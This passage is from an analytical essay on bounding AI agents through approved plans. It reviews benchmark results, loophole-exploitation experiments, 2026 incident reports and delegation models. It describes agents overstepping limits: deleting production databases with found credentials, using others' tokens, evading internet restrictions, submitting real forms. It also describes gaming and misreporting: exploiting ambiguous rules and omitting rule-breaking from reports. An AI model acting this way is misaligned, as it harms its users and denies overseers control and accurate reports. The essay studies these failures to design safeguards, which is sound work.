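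It contains 69 kinds of job, each based on a documented accident, security flaw or known behaviour of a tool. Each job has 32 versions of the request, which makes 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in three ways:

- **Clarity of intent**, with four levels. The clearest states the action in full. The others strip out context and add hints that the system is in live use.
- **Certainty of target**, with four levels. The clearest names one object exactly. The others use phrases such as "the old one", which fit several objects.
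- **Possible damage**, with two levels. The request places the same operation either on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

For each job, the researchers listed in advance what the agent should change and what it had to leave alone. A program then compared the system's state before and after the run and checked the changes against these lists. A run crosses a boundary if the agent changes the wrong object or does more than the job requires, for example by using a sweeping command where a narrow one would do. A run is a safe success if the agent makes the intended changes and no others. An agent that deletes the right accounts but also the orders attached to them can get a perfect adherence score, but its run is not a safe success.

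### How often the agents crossed a boundary

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and the program that runs it (all figures are percentages):

| Program and model | Runs in which it acted | Crossed a boundary, of all runs | Crossed a boundary, of runs in which it acted | Asked the user, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
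| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |

The agent crossed a boundary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The abstract reports 55.8–67.8% because it includes only runs in which the agent acted.

Four of the five combinations crossed a boundary in nearly the same share of the runs in which they acted, but they differed much more in how often they acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes, at 36.8% of all runs, and also the most boundary crossings. The Haiku agents did less harm mainly because they acted less often. This is a little disappointing, because an agent that stops when a request is unclear should be left with easier requests and do better on them.

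Vaguer wording made the agents act less often, but not by much. Across all five combinations, the share of runs in which they acted fell from 72.3% to 58.5% as the intent became less clear, and from 70.9% to 59.5% as the target became less certain. The quality of the actions fell much further when the target was uncertain:

| | Target named exactly | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
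| Safe success, of runs in which it acted | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed the wrong object, of runs in which it acted | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Did more than required, of runs in which it acted | 31.4% | 87.0% |

The success rate in the last column is low partly because of the test's design. If "the old one" fits several objects and only one counts as right, an agent that guesses will usually be wrong. It matters more that the agents acted anyway in about three runs out of five. Multiplying the shares shows that boundary crossings rose from about 23% of all runs to about 54%, even though the agents acted less often.

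Possible damage barely affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. A sensible executor would respond much more to the possible damage. If it has a 20% chance of picking the wrong target, it should ask whenever a mistake would do more than five times as much harm as asking, counting the time of the person who has to answer. There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the container would have found the same system either way. The levels for intent also included hints of live use, and the agents acted less often there, but those levels also left out context.

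The kind of system mattered more. Agents did more than required in 14.4% of runs on jobs such as managing work items, but in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared mechanisms, such as the rules that route traffic, because changing one affects much more than the object someone named. The 77.2% figure is rough, since the paper lists seven infrastructure and monitoring jobs in one place and three in another.

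### What these figures measure

UnderspecBench counts deviations and badly filled gaps together. Deleting the wrong branch is a deviation if the user named the right one, and a badly filled gap if the user wrote only "the old one". The first column of the second table therefore includes many deviations, while the second column mostly reflects gaps. Even with an exact target, the agent crossed a boundary in about a third of the runs in which it acted, so better wording wouldn't have prevented all the harm.

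These were also single instructions that nobody had developed into a plan. A planner that had explored the system first would often have named the branch, and a person might have noticed if it was the wrong one. Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation of individual actions, so the agents acted on their guesses without anyone checking them. They used fairly small models, and no flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The results are good evidence that these agents tended to fill gaps by picking a plausible object and carrying on, but the rates do not estimate q, the risk of unacceptable gap-filling under an approved plan.

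### Do agents ask or guess?

When the agents in UnderspecBench didn't act, they almost never refused outright. They asked a question or stopped with an analysis or a dry run. DeepSeek-v4 did neither in most of its inactive runs, and apparently ended them without an informative message. A model classified the final messages, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 85.

Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but asking didn't rise steadily as the intent became vaguer. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% of runs at the four levels. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas a vague purpose gives it nothing definite to ask about. This is plausible, and it suggests that an agent may not ask about some of the gaps in the developer's database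 plan. If it finds three fields that might mean "closed", it has an obvious question for her, but if it finds an administrator's password, it has a working login and may not notice that there is anything to ask.

The program that runs the model also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a dry run. Ji and colleagues guess that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a ready-made tool. If they are right, the model and the program together determine how gaps in a plan get filled, and someone who tests the model in one program can't assume it will ask as often in another.

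Other researchers measure how well agents ask questions when told to. *ClarEval* (2026) instructs the coding agent to ask rather than guess when a task is ambiguous. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has the agent interview a simulated client before building software, and requires it to clarify details such as the inputs and outputs. A supervising model checks each of the client's answers before the agent sees it. These are reasonable tests of skill, but an agent could do well on both and still ask nothing halfway through an approved plan if nobody has reminded it to.

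An agent that asks often may also ask at the wrong times. If it questioned every instruction, it would catch every vague one but needlessly question every clear one. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to decide whether a question is worth asking. The trained agent questioned 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, the best result on both measures among the methods compared. Some methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how well they judged when to ask. Training can therefore improve this judgment, at least for instructions that are vague from the start. But a gap in a plan often appears only during the work, when a deletion fails or a login doesn't work.

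### When the executor has a reason to misread

The agents discussed so far had no evident reason to prefer a wrong reading. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models such a reason in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. In their first experiment, the model's standing instructions were to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible but still comply with the user. The user then asked for "some". Giving away several would be the natural response, and giving none would be disobedience. Giving exactly one is a loophole because it fits the word "some" but not what the user meant.

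Llama-3.1-70B gave one object in 318 of 480 trials, about two thirds. Gemini 2.0 Flash also used the loophole. When asked separately, both models said every time that the user wanted more than one, so they hadn't misunderstood the word. Like the agents in UnderspecBench, they hardly responded to the stakes, giving one object whether they had ten or ten thousand, and whatever the object was worth.

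The second experiment used a card game with ambiguous rules. Under one rule, a player earns 10 points if the card is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and otherwise earns 90. Suppose the card is heart-shaped and black, with an H. If the rule means "(diamond and white) or H", the player earns 10. If it means "diamond and (white or H)", the player earns 90. In one published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first worked out that it should get 10 points. It then considered the other reading and claimed 90, because its instructions were to get as many points as possible.

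Choi and colleagues also ran each case with the two payoffs swapped. A model that always read the rule the same way would get the better payoff in only one of the two versions, and so score 50 on a scale where 100 means always taking the better payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more than the other commercial models, but still scored far below 100. When the rule allowed only one answer, Claude gave that answer in 93% of cases, even though the other had a higher payoff.

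A model like this is the executor the critic has in mind, with a low rate of deviation and a high q.

The evidence is limited, though, because the models are from 2024 and early 2025, each trial was a single exchange, and the researchers supplied the conflicting goal themselves. GPT-4o exploited the card game less than Claude or Gemini, and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generally didn't use the loopholes at all. A similar experiment with tax rules is hard to interpret because many models believed the government would prefer people to pay less tax. Nobody would deliberately tell an executor to work against its principal, but training or instructions that reward finishing the job could have a similar effect when the acceptable response to an open choice is to stop.

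### Silence and disobedience in real use

In several incidents in 2026, agents went beyond their task. Some made a choice that nobody had settled for them, and this section treats those as cases where the plan was silent. Others broke an instruction or went around a barrier, which counts as disobedience. Press reports seldom give the complete instructions, so some of these labels are tentative. The incidents also can't show how often such failures happen, because uneventful runs don't get reported.

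**The plan was mostly silent in the PocketOS case.** In late April, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to run their businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), when its credentials didn't match, it searched the code instead of stopping, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Crane wrote that it did this "entirely on its own initiative", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. This deleted both the production data and the backups. The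 hosting company later recovered the data, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

This is very close to the invented database example. As far as the reports show, nobody had told the agent what to do about a failed login or whether it could use other credentials it found. The deletion was outside the staging task, so if the instructions confined the agent to staging, it also deviated from them. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That fits the facts, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

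In June, an internal OpenAI research model had to deploy code on a cryptocurrency test network and couldn't get the free tokens it needed. It used tokens from somebody else's account, having reasoned that they were worthless and effectively abandoned. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* notes that the model left the source of the funds out of its final report. OpenAI found the incident three months later and concluded that a model can substitute its own judgment about harm for the account holder's permission. The tokens had no monetary value, but a principal who approves a plan can't give permission on behalf of strangers whose property the executor finds.

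In two cases from Anthropic, the plan was probably silent about what the model did. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes a Claude agent that got past a paywall to collect vote counts in Georgia during an internal statistics project. A company spokesperson said it did this "without being asked to". In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site and submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The instruction left almost every choice to the model, and a person given the same job would probably have skipped the page.

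OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During an internal test on a public benchmark, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent about an hour finding a way around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Although the two sets of instructions conflicted, this was disobedience, because the word "only" and the restrictions had each ruled out a public submission.

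OpenAI adds that earlier models gave up on the public submission, and that previous models generally stopped and returned to the user when they met such a barrier. Some of their apparent restraint was therefore probably a lack of persistence. An approver may have learned from these models to expect an executor to come back to her when something is blocked, but she can't rely on that once developers train models to keep trying.

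In February, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the rule was lost when the software condensed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory. If so, Yue had ruled out acting without her approval, but the agent was working without that rule. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and trained the long-running model to do better.

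According to Mint, an unreleased Anthropic model was told to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version wasn't available, it went to the real website and submitted the real form. Nobody seems to have told it what to do if the practice form was missing, but this was still disobedience because the instruction excluded the real form.

Some losses are accidents. In November, a law professor asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old notes, and Claude deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* treats this as an error in execution rather than misplaced initiative. Claude reported the deletion itself, and the files were still on Dropbox.

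On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of concerns about this general problem. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. It had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The press reports give no rates, and they don't show whether the model acted where its instructions were silent or disobeyed them, since "scope" covers both. The case does suggest that written rules on scope are hard to train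 into a model that is also meant to be persistent.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it about the same as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports its work. An approver who isn't told about an obstacle will probably approve the same plan again. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how far OpenAI corrected the fault in the shelved model.

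SmarterArticles also cites an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of runs. An agent can do that by disobeying its instructions or by acting where they don't cover the situation, so this figure doesn't estimate q either.

### How well do people do?

A trained person also has to guess what somebody else would have wanted. Armies formally address this by including a statement of the commander's intent in each order, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits the situation. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, studied how well this works in US Army battalions.

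Researchers gave company commanders reports of new situations and recorded how they would respond. Each battalion commander, who had already described the response he expected, then judged whether his subordinates' answers matched his intent. There were four battalions, with four company commanders in each and two reports per officer, making 32 cases. According to an account of the study republished by Colorado Firecamp, which trains wildland firefighters, 17 answers (53%) matched, three of them by coincidence. Excluding those three leaves 14, or 44%.

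An unsigned summary attached to an online copy of the chapter by Shattuck and Woods gives 34% instead, which would be 11 of 32. Removing the three coincidences doesn't explain the difference. The 53% figure is better to use because its source also gives the counts behind it. But with only 32 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 69%, and that range assumes the cases were independent, which they weren't quite.

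These officers shared a profession and a chain of command with the person whose intent they had to follow, and they had a written statement of it, yet they matched it only 53% of the time. An approver therefore shouldn't expect an executor to infer her wishes reliably just because it is intelligent and has read the plan. The 53% isn't comparable with the rates in UnderspecBench, because the battalion commanders compared each answer with the one they had expected and may have found some of the others acceptable too. If so, the officers' q was lower than 47%, the share of answers that didn't match.

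## Do plans still bound the executor usefully?

An executor that often misjudges what the approver wanted can still be safe to use if the plan leaves it no terrible options. This is a strong reply to the critic because it holds even though the executor settles the open choices and nobody can fully trust it. A plan can rule out some actions, such as touching the production database. It can also limit how long the executor works and how much it spends, and set when it must stop. Afterwards, people can check the executor's actions against the plan.

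*Role Architectures* makes roughly this case. Drexler expects to work with models that "(only) usually do approximately what we want" and that occasionally make serious mistakes, so he would give each system a narrow role with a designated set of actions and limited stakes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view. Someone willing to delegate any decision at all needs an agent whose values match theirs almost perfectly, but if they delegate only a particular kind of problem, they can gain even from a significantly misaligned agent, provided that it is better informed or has better options. An approved plan moves the developer towards this narrower kind of delegation.

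### What a cap on discretion is worth

Economists have a standard model of this problem, which Bengt Holmström introduced in work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation*. A principal lets a better-informed agent choose a number, but the two prefer different numbers, and the principal can't use payments to influence the choice. She can only decide in advance which numbers to allow.

To apply this to the database, suppose nobody can use staging while the executor clears it out. If the executor spends too little time, the clear-out is incomplete, and if it spends too much, the developer's colleagues wait longer than necessary. Let θ be the best length in hours, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Only the executor can examine the database and find θ. It prefers to spend θ + b hours, perhaps because its training rewarded thoroughness. The difference b is called its bias. If the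 clear-out takes a hours, the developer loses (a − θ)², so an error of 20 minutes is as bad as four errors of 10 minutes.

She could write the plan in three ways.

**A fixed time.** The plan says "take exactly c hours". Her average loss is

∫₀¹ (c − θ)² dθ = (c − 1/2)² + 1/12

This is smallest when c is half an hour, and the loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

Under full discretion, the plan doesn't mention time, and the executor takes θ + b hours. This is always off by b, so the loss is b².

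**A cap.** The plan says "take no more than c hours". When θ is at most c − b, the executor's preferred time is within the cap, and the developer loses b². When θ is higher, it takes c hours and she loses (c − θ)². Her average loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

= b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Putting that cap back into the formula gives

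L(1 − b) = b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

The executor gets its preferred time in a fraction 1 − 2b of cases. That fraction can't be negative, so the formula holds only for b up to 1/2.

| Bias | Fixed time | Full discretion | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (6 minutes) | 0.083 | 0.010 | 54 minutes | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 (18 minutes) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 42 minutes | 0.054 |
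| 0.5 (30 minutes) | 0.083 | 0.250 | 30 minutes | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, the cap is much better than either a rigid plan or full discretion. With a bias of 0.1, it is only 13% better than full discretion, because there is little to correct. With a bias of 0.5, the executor would always choose at least 30 minutes, which is the most the cap allows, so it takes 30 minutes every time and the cap is no better than a fixed time.

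*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) shows that the best cap is the time the developer would choose herself if she knew only that the executor wanted more than she had allowed. With the cap at 1 − b, the executor reaches it only when θ is above 1 − 2b, and θ averages 1 − b in those cases. The paper credits Holmström with proving that an interval, such as every time up to a cap, is the best set to allow in this setting. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows more generally that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

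In this model, approving a bounded plan can be better than either dictating the action or leaving the executor free. But the executor's bias still matters a lot. When the bias is 0.1, the best cap reduces the loss from full discretion by 13%, while halving the bias without a cap would reduce it by 75%.

### Does the developer need to know the bias?

The model assumes that she knows the executor's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues call unrealistic for AI systems. A moderate mistake adds little to her loss, though. If she sets a 54-minute cap because she thinks the bias is 0.1, but it is 0.3, her loss is 0.063 instead of the 0.054 she could have had. That is still a smaller loss than with a fixed time or full discretion. If she makes the opposite mistake and sets a 42-minute cap for an executor with a bias of 0.1, her loss is 0.015, and she would have done better to set no cap.

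Caps are most valuable when the bias might be very large. An executor with a bias of three hours would cause a loss of 9 under full discretion. With a 42-minute cap, it would take 42 minutes every time, for an average loss of 0.123. The cap slightly increases the developer's loss when the executor is good, but prevents a very large loss when the executor is very bad. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* supports setting the same cap for every agent, whatever the mix of preferences among them, if the principal minds large errors sufficiently more than small ones.

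She needs to know the direction of the bias. If the executor tends to stop 18 minutes too early, the 42-minute cap never affects it, and she loses 0.090, the same as if it had full discretion. She would need to set a minimum time instead. The direction may also change when a company updates its model. OpenAI's earlier models tended to give up when blocked, while its long-running model kept looking for a way through.

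The calculation also depends on how likely each value of θ is. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, consider a principal who doesn't know these probabilities and judges each rule by its worst case. For her, no fixed set of permitted actions improves on full discretion when the bias b is at most 1/2. A cap doesn't stop the executor from overshooting by its whole bias when θ is low. She can do better by drawing the permitted set at random, but with a bias of 0.3, by their formula, this only lowers the worst-case loss from 0.090 to 0.081, and few developers would randomize their plans for so small a gain.

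Finally, the executor in the model always knows the best action, but real executors are often mistaken. Suppose its estimates of θ have a standard deviation of 0.3 around the true value and it acts on them without correcting for the error. Full discretion then loses about 0.10 even with a bias of only 0.1, and the fixed half hour is better. It can therefore make sense to give less discretion to a well-meaning executor that has poor judgment.

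### What happens when there are several choices?

A cap on time doesn't limit the executor's other choices. Suppose the executor makes four separate choices like this one, each with a bias of 0.3. With full discretion, the total loss is 0.36. Capping one choice reduces the total by 10%, to 0.324, and capping all four reduces it by 40%, to 0.216. A plan with one strict limit can look well controlled even if most of the risk comes from choices it doesn't limit.

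A shared limit sometimes works better than separate ones. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner 2022) studies a principal who delegates several decisions at once. Suppose the executor has two databases to clear, and the plan gives it exactly one hour for both. It is biased toward spending more time on each, but it can only lengthen one job by shortening the other. If the bias is the same for both, it cancels out, and the executor divides the hour according to what the two jobs need. The total loss is 1/12, or 0.083, whatever the size of the bias. Separate caps would lose 0.017 with a bias of 0.1, 0.108 with a bias of 0.3 and 0.167 with a bias of 0.5, so the shared hour is better at the two larger biases but worse at the smallest. In Kleiner's uniform example, when the bias is so large that separate delegation is worthless, the best rule is to fix the total and let the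 agent divide it.

A short menu can also be better than a cap. *Random Cap* (2026) gives an example, translated here into minutes, in which the right time is either 24 or 54 and an executor free to choose always takes six minutes more. With a cap of 54, the executor takes 30 minutes when 24 would have been right. If the plan allows only 24 or 54, it takes 24 in that case, because 24 is closer to 30 than 54 is. Leaving out the options in between gives the right result both times. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, see the same logic in jury instructions. Jurors who are unsure about a murder charge may want to compromise by convicting on a lesser one, so judges tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

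All of these rules require somebody to know what the choices are. The developer can't cap a kind of action she has never thought of, unless she forbids everything the plan doesn't mention.

### Delegation envelopes

Many of the choices a plan leaves open aren't numerical, so it is often easier to describe a bound as a set of permitted actions. Armesto and Kolb define a delegation envelope, which contains an action if it fits the task, relies on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method and comes within the executor's authority. The executor may take actions inside the envelope without asking. It must ask about actions at the boundary, and if an action is outside, it must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing.

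The probability that an action passes all four tests must reach a threshold that rises with the action's risk. If each test independently has a 97% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. That might be enough for creating a temporary file but not for deleting an account.

The envelopes have a *tightening property*, which means that making some tests stricter without relaxing any never allows an action that the old envelope excluded. The developer can therefore add "use only your own login" without permitting anything new. The property doesn't apply if she also gives the executor more to work with. For example, if she adds a tool for copying files to the company's server so that the executor can store the backup there, it could copy other files there too.

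A narrower set of options isn't necessarily safer, though. The rule about logins halves the plan's 72 combinations of open choices and keeps all four acceptable ones. Suppose she instead adds "every closed account must be gone by morning". The executor can then no longer skip a blocked account or stop to ask, which also leaves 36 combinations. None of them is acceptable, because the executor can only handle a blocked deletion by deleting the orders or switching off the rule that protects them.

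Armesto and Kolb also show that checking each action separately isn't enough. In their example, a company may let someone draft a payment and, on another occasion, approve one, but forbid the same person from doing both in one workflow. An envelope therefore also needs a test for the whole sequence, covering such things as the order of steps and the total risk. The database example has similar problems:

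- The executor may delete closed accounts, and it may delete temporary tables that it created. If it saved the backup in one of those tables, doing both destroys the accounts and their only copy.
- It may read account records, and it may write files to a shared folder. Together, these let it put customers' addresses where other departments can see them.
- It may delete any one account that meets the definition of closed, but the developer would want to know if 4,000 accounts met it.

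A list of 100 permitted actions contains 4,950 different pairs, not counting longer sequences or the order within a pair, so nobody can review them all by hand. A plan is better in this respect because it describes a sequence, while a list of permissions usually allows or refuses actions one at a time. The plan "Back them up, delete them" already puts the backup first, and the developer could add that the backup must still exist at the end.

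### Written and enforced bounds

A *written bound* is a sentence that the executor reads, and it works only if the executor complies. An *enforced bound* is a limit that something other than the executor applies, such as a database that rejects its login. The delegation model assumes the agent can't choose anything outside the permitted set, so it describes enforced bounds.

The PocketOS deletion shows the difference. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the agent's later statement, which quotes rules against guessing and against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, but the agent deleted the storage volume through the hosting company's interface. Read literally, the second rule didn't cover this, though its purpose was clear. The enforced limits were also very weak. According to Techzine's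 *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the access token was intended for a limited function but gave broad permissions. The hosting company's system didn't ask for confirmation. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed or intended. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the founder also considered the surrounding systems more important than the model's decisions.

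Experiments show how often written bounds fail. In *Concordat* (2026), customer-service agents had a written rule to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. No agent broke it when customers were cooperative, but when customers pressured them, Anthropic's Haiku model broke it in 29 of 128 runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50. The researchers also built a version that generally withheld the tools for making changes until the customer said yes, and it made no unconfirmed changes. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that agents without enforced limits broke enforceable rules in 20–78% of task executions, depending on the setting. Enforcing the rules prevented these violations without reducing the agents' success at their tasks.

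*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that they couldn't finish without overriding someone else's authority. In most of the violations the researchers examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents broke a rule more often when it appeared in an internal document than when the user stated it. A bound in an approved plan may therefore work better than one in a company handbook, because the plan is closer to a user's instruction. These studies mostly used older, smaller or open models, and the best current models may comply more often.

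Even occasional failures matter in the delegation model. Suppose the executor ignores a written 42-minute cap in a quarter of its runs, roughly the rate under pressure in *Concordat*. The average loss rises only from 0.054 to 0.063 with a bias of 0.3, but from 0.123 to about 2.3 with a bias of three hours. Written bounds are a reasonable way to correct an executor that is already fairly good, but they protect poorly against a very bad one.

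The developer could apply several bounds to her database in either form:

| Bound | Written in the plan | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of production | "Work only in staging" | A login that production rejects |
| Keep the orders | "Do not delete orders" | A login that can't delete orders or switch off the rule protecting them |
| Limit the number of deletions | "Stop after 50 accounts" | A deletion tool that refuses the 51st |
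| Use only the agent's own login | "Use only your own login" | No administrator's password anywhere the agent can find it |
| Keep accounts that people need | "Skip any account a colleague still uses" | None, unless somebody supplies a list |

The last row shows the limits of enforcement. A database can check who is logged in and count deletions, but it has no record of which accounts her colleagues still care about. Either someone has to list those accounts, or the executor has to judge which ones they are. Enforced bounds can also have gaps. For example, an OpenAI model found a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet.

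Some controls are partly written and partly enforced. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can overrule the executor, but it can also make mistakes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, doesn't count enforcement as deterministic if a language model writes the code that enforces the rules. Such a model can give different results for the same case, and attackers may be able to influence it through text it reads.

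### The plan as a record

A plan's limits can help people discover what went wrong even if nobody enforces them. An investigator who finds a deletion in production can call it a deviation, because the plan says "staging". If the investigator had only the developer's original request to "clear out the old test accounts", the deletion might look like a misunderstanding.

The investigator needs a log of actions, because neither the executor's report nor the result is enough. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents' final reports often didn't disclose that they had broken a rule. *Concordat* points out that a test of outcomes can't distinguish a change the customer agreed to from one made over the customer's objection. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange medical care for patients. In seven of its hardest scenarios, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of those runs respected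 all the permissions.

For the database, the most useful log would come from the database itself, since the executor might be able to leave things out of its own. With that log and the plan, the developer could check several things quite quickly:

- whether the backup finished before the first deletion
- whether the backup contains every record that the executor removed, including any orders
- whether the executor used any login other than its own
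- whether it changed any of the rules that protect the data

She can use the plan's text directly for only the first of these checks and part of the second. The plan contains nothing about orders, logins or rules that she could compare with the log. So every limit she writes into the plan also makes the later check more useful.

Checking afterwards doesn't prevent harm, and it may not deter an AI executor as it would a person. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models a purchasing job and an environmental rule under which the permitted suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. They found that stating a penalty can backfire, because it turns a duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favours breaking the rule. The record is more reliably useful for repairing the damage and deciding how much discretion to give the same executor next time.

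## Can more detail or more check-ins remove the executor's discretion?

A cap or a restricted login still leaves the executor choices within those limits. The developer could try to remove those choices by writing a longer plan, or by having the executor ask her whenever the plan doesn't cover a situation. She could even try to check in advance how it would act in every situation.

### A longer plan

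One sentence in a plan can take a choice away from the executor almost completely. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) tested three models on 40 customer-service tasks in which the agent could look up either of two records first. Without a plan, the agents usually began with whichever record came first in the customer's list. Reversing the list cut the share of runs that began with the originally first record by 63–98 percentage points. When a plan named the record to check first, changing which record it named shifted the share of runs that began with a given record by 97–100 points, regardless of the list's order.

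But a plan that settles a choice doesn't necessarily settle it well. When Li and colleagues let the agents finish whole tasks, the effect of having a plan ranged from a 19.4-point fall in the success rate to an 8.3-point rise, and most of these differences could have been due to chance.

A longer plan also contains more that can go out of date. Suppose each detail has a 2% chance of being wrong by the time the executor reaches it. A plan with five details then has about a 10% chance of containing a wrong one, and a plan with 30 about a 45% chance. The 2% is invented, and there seems to be no good measurement of how often detailed plans fail this way.

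A wrong detail can even give the executor a choice it wouldn't otherwise have. If the developer names 43 closed accounts to delete and a colleague reopens one before the work starts, the executor can delete it because it is on the list, or skip it because it is no longer closed. Under the vaguer instruction to delete closed accounts, the executor would have had to skip it.

### How well do people judge AI plans?

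Extra detail helps the developer only if she notices when it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants. An assistant built on GPT-3.5 wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action during execution, do both or do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

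The researchers had chosen three tasks with sound plans and three with flawed ones. The table shows how often participants judged the plan correctly, as a range across the four groups, and how often the assistant succeeded when nobody could intervene:

| Task | Plan | Correct judgements | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
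| Book a TV repair | flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | sound | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | sound | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | sound | 75–85% | 6% |

Participants trusted nearly everything. Their average of 50% is what someone would score by trusting all six plans without reading them.

The last column shows that the credit card plan usually worked, so trusting it looks less foolish, although He and colleagues counted it as a mistake to trust any plan without full marks. Trust in the currency plan is much better evidence of poor judgement. That plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant carried out only one action per step, so the assistant always missed a transaction unless somebody edited the plan. The onboarding tutorial had covered this rule, yet 73–89% of participants trusted the plan.

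The trip plan failed for the opposite reason. It got full marks for covering the request and including all the necessary details, but it left the most important choice, which itinerary to select, to the assistant, which often picked one that didn't match the request. Letting participants correct each action raised the success rate only to about 23%, and most of them didn't correct the choice of itinerary.

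Participants who could edit the plans improved the currency plan slightly but made all three sound plans worse. They also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

GPT-3.5 is very old, and the participants had only pennies at stake. A developer reviewing a plan for her own project knows much more about it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they also seem less trusting than the participants, though they may not be rejecting the right plans.

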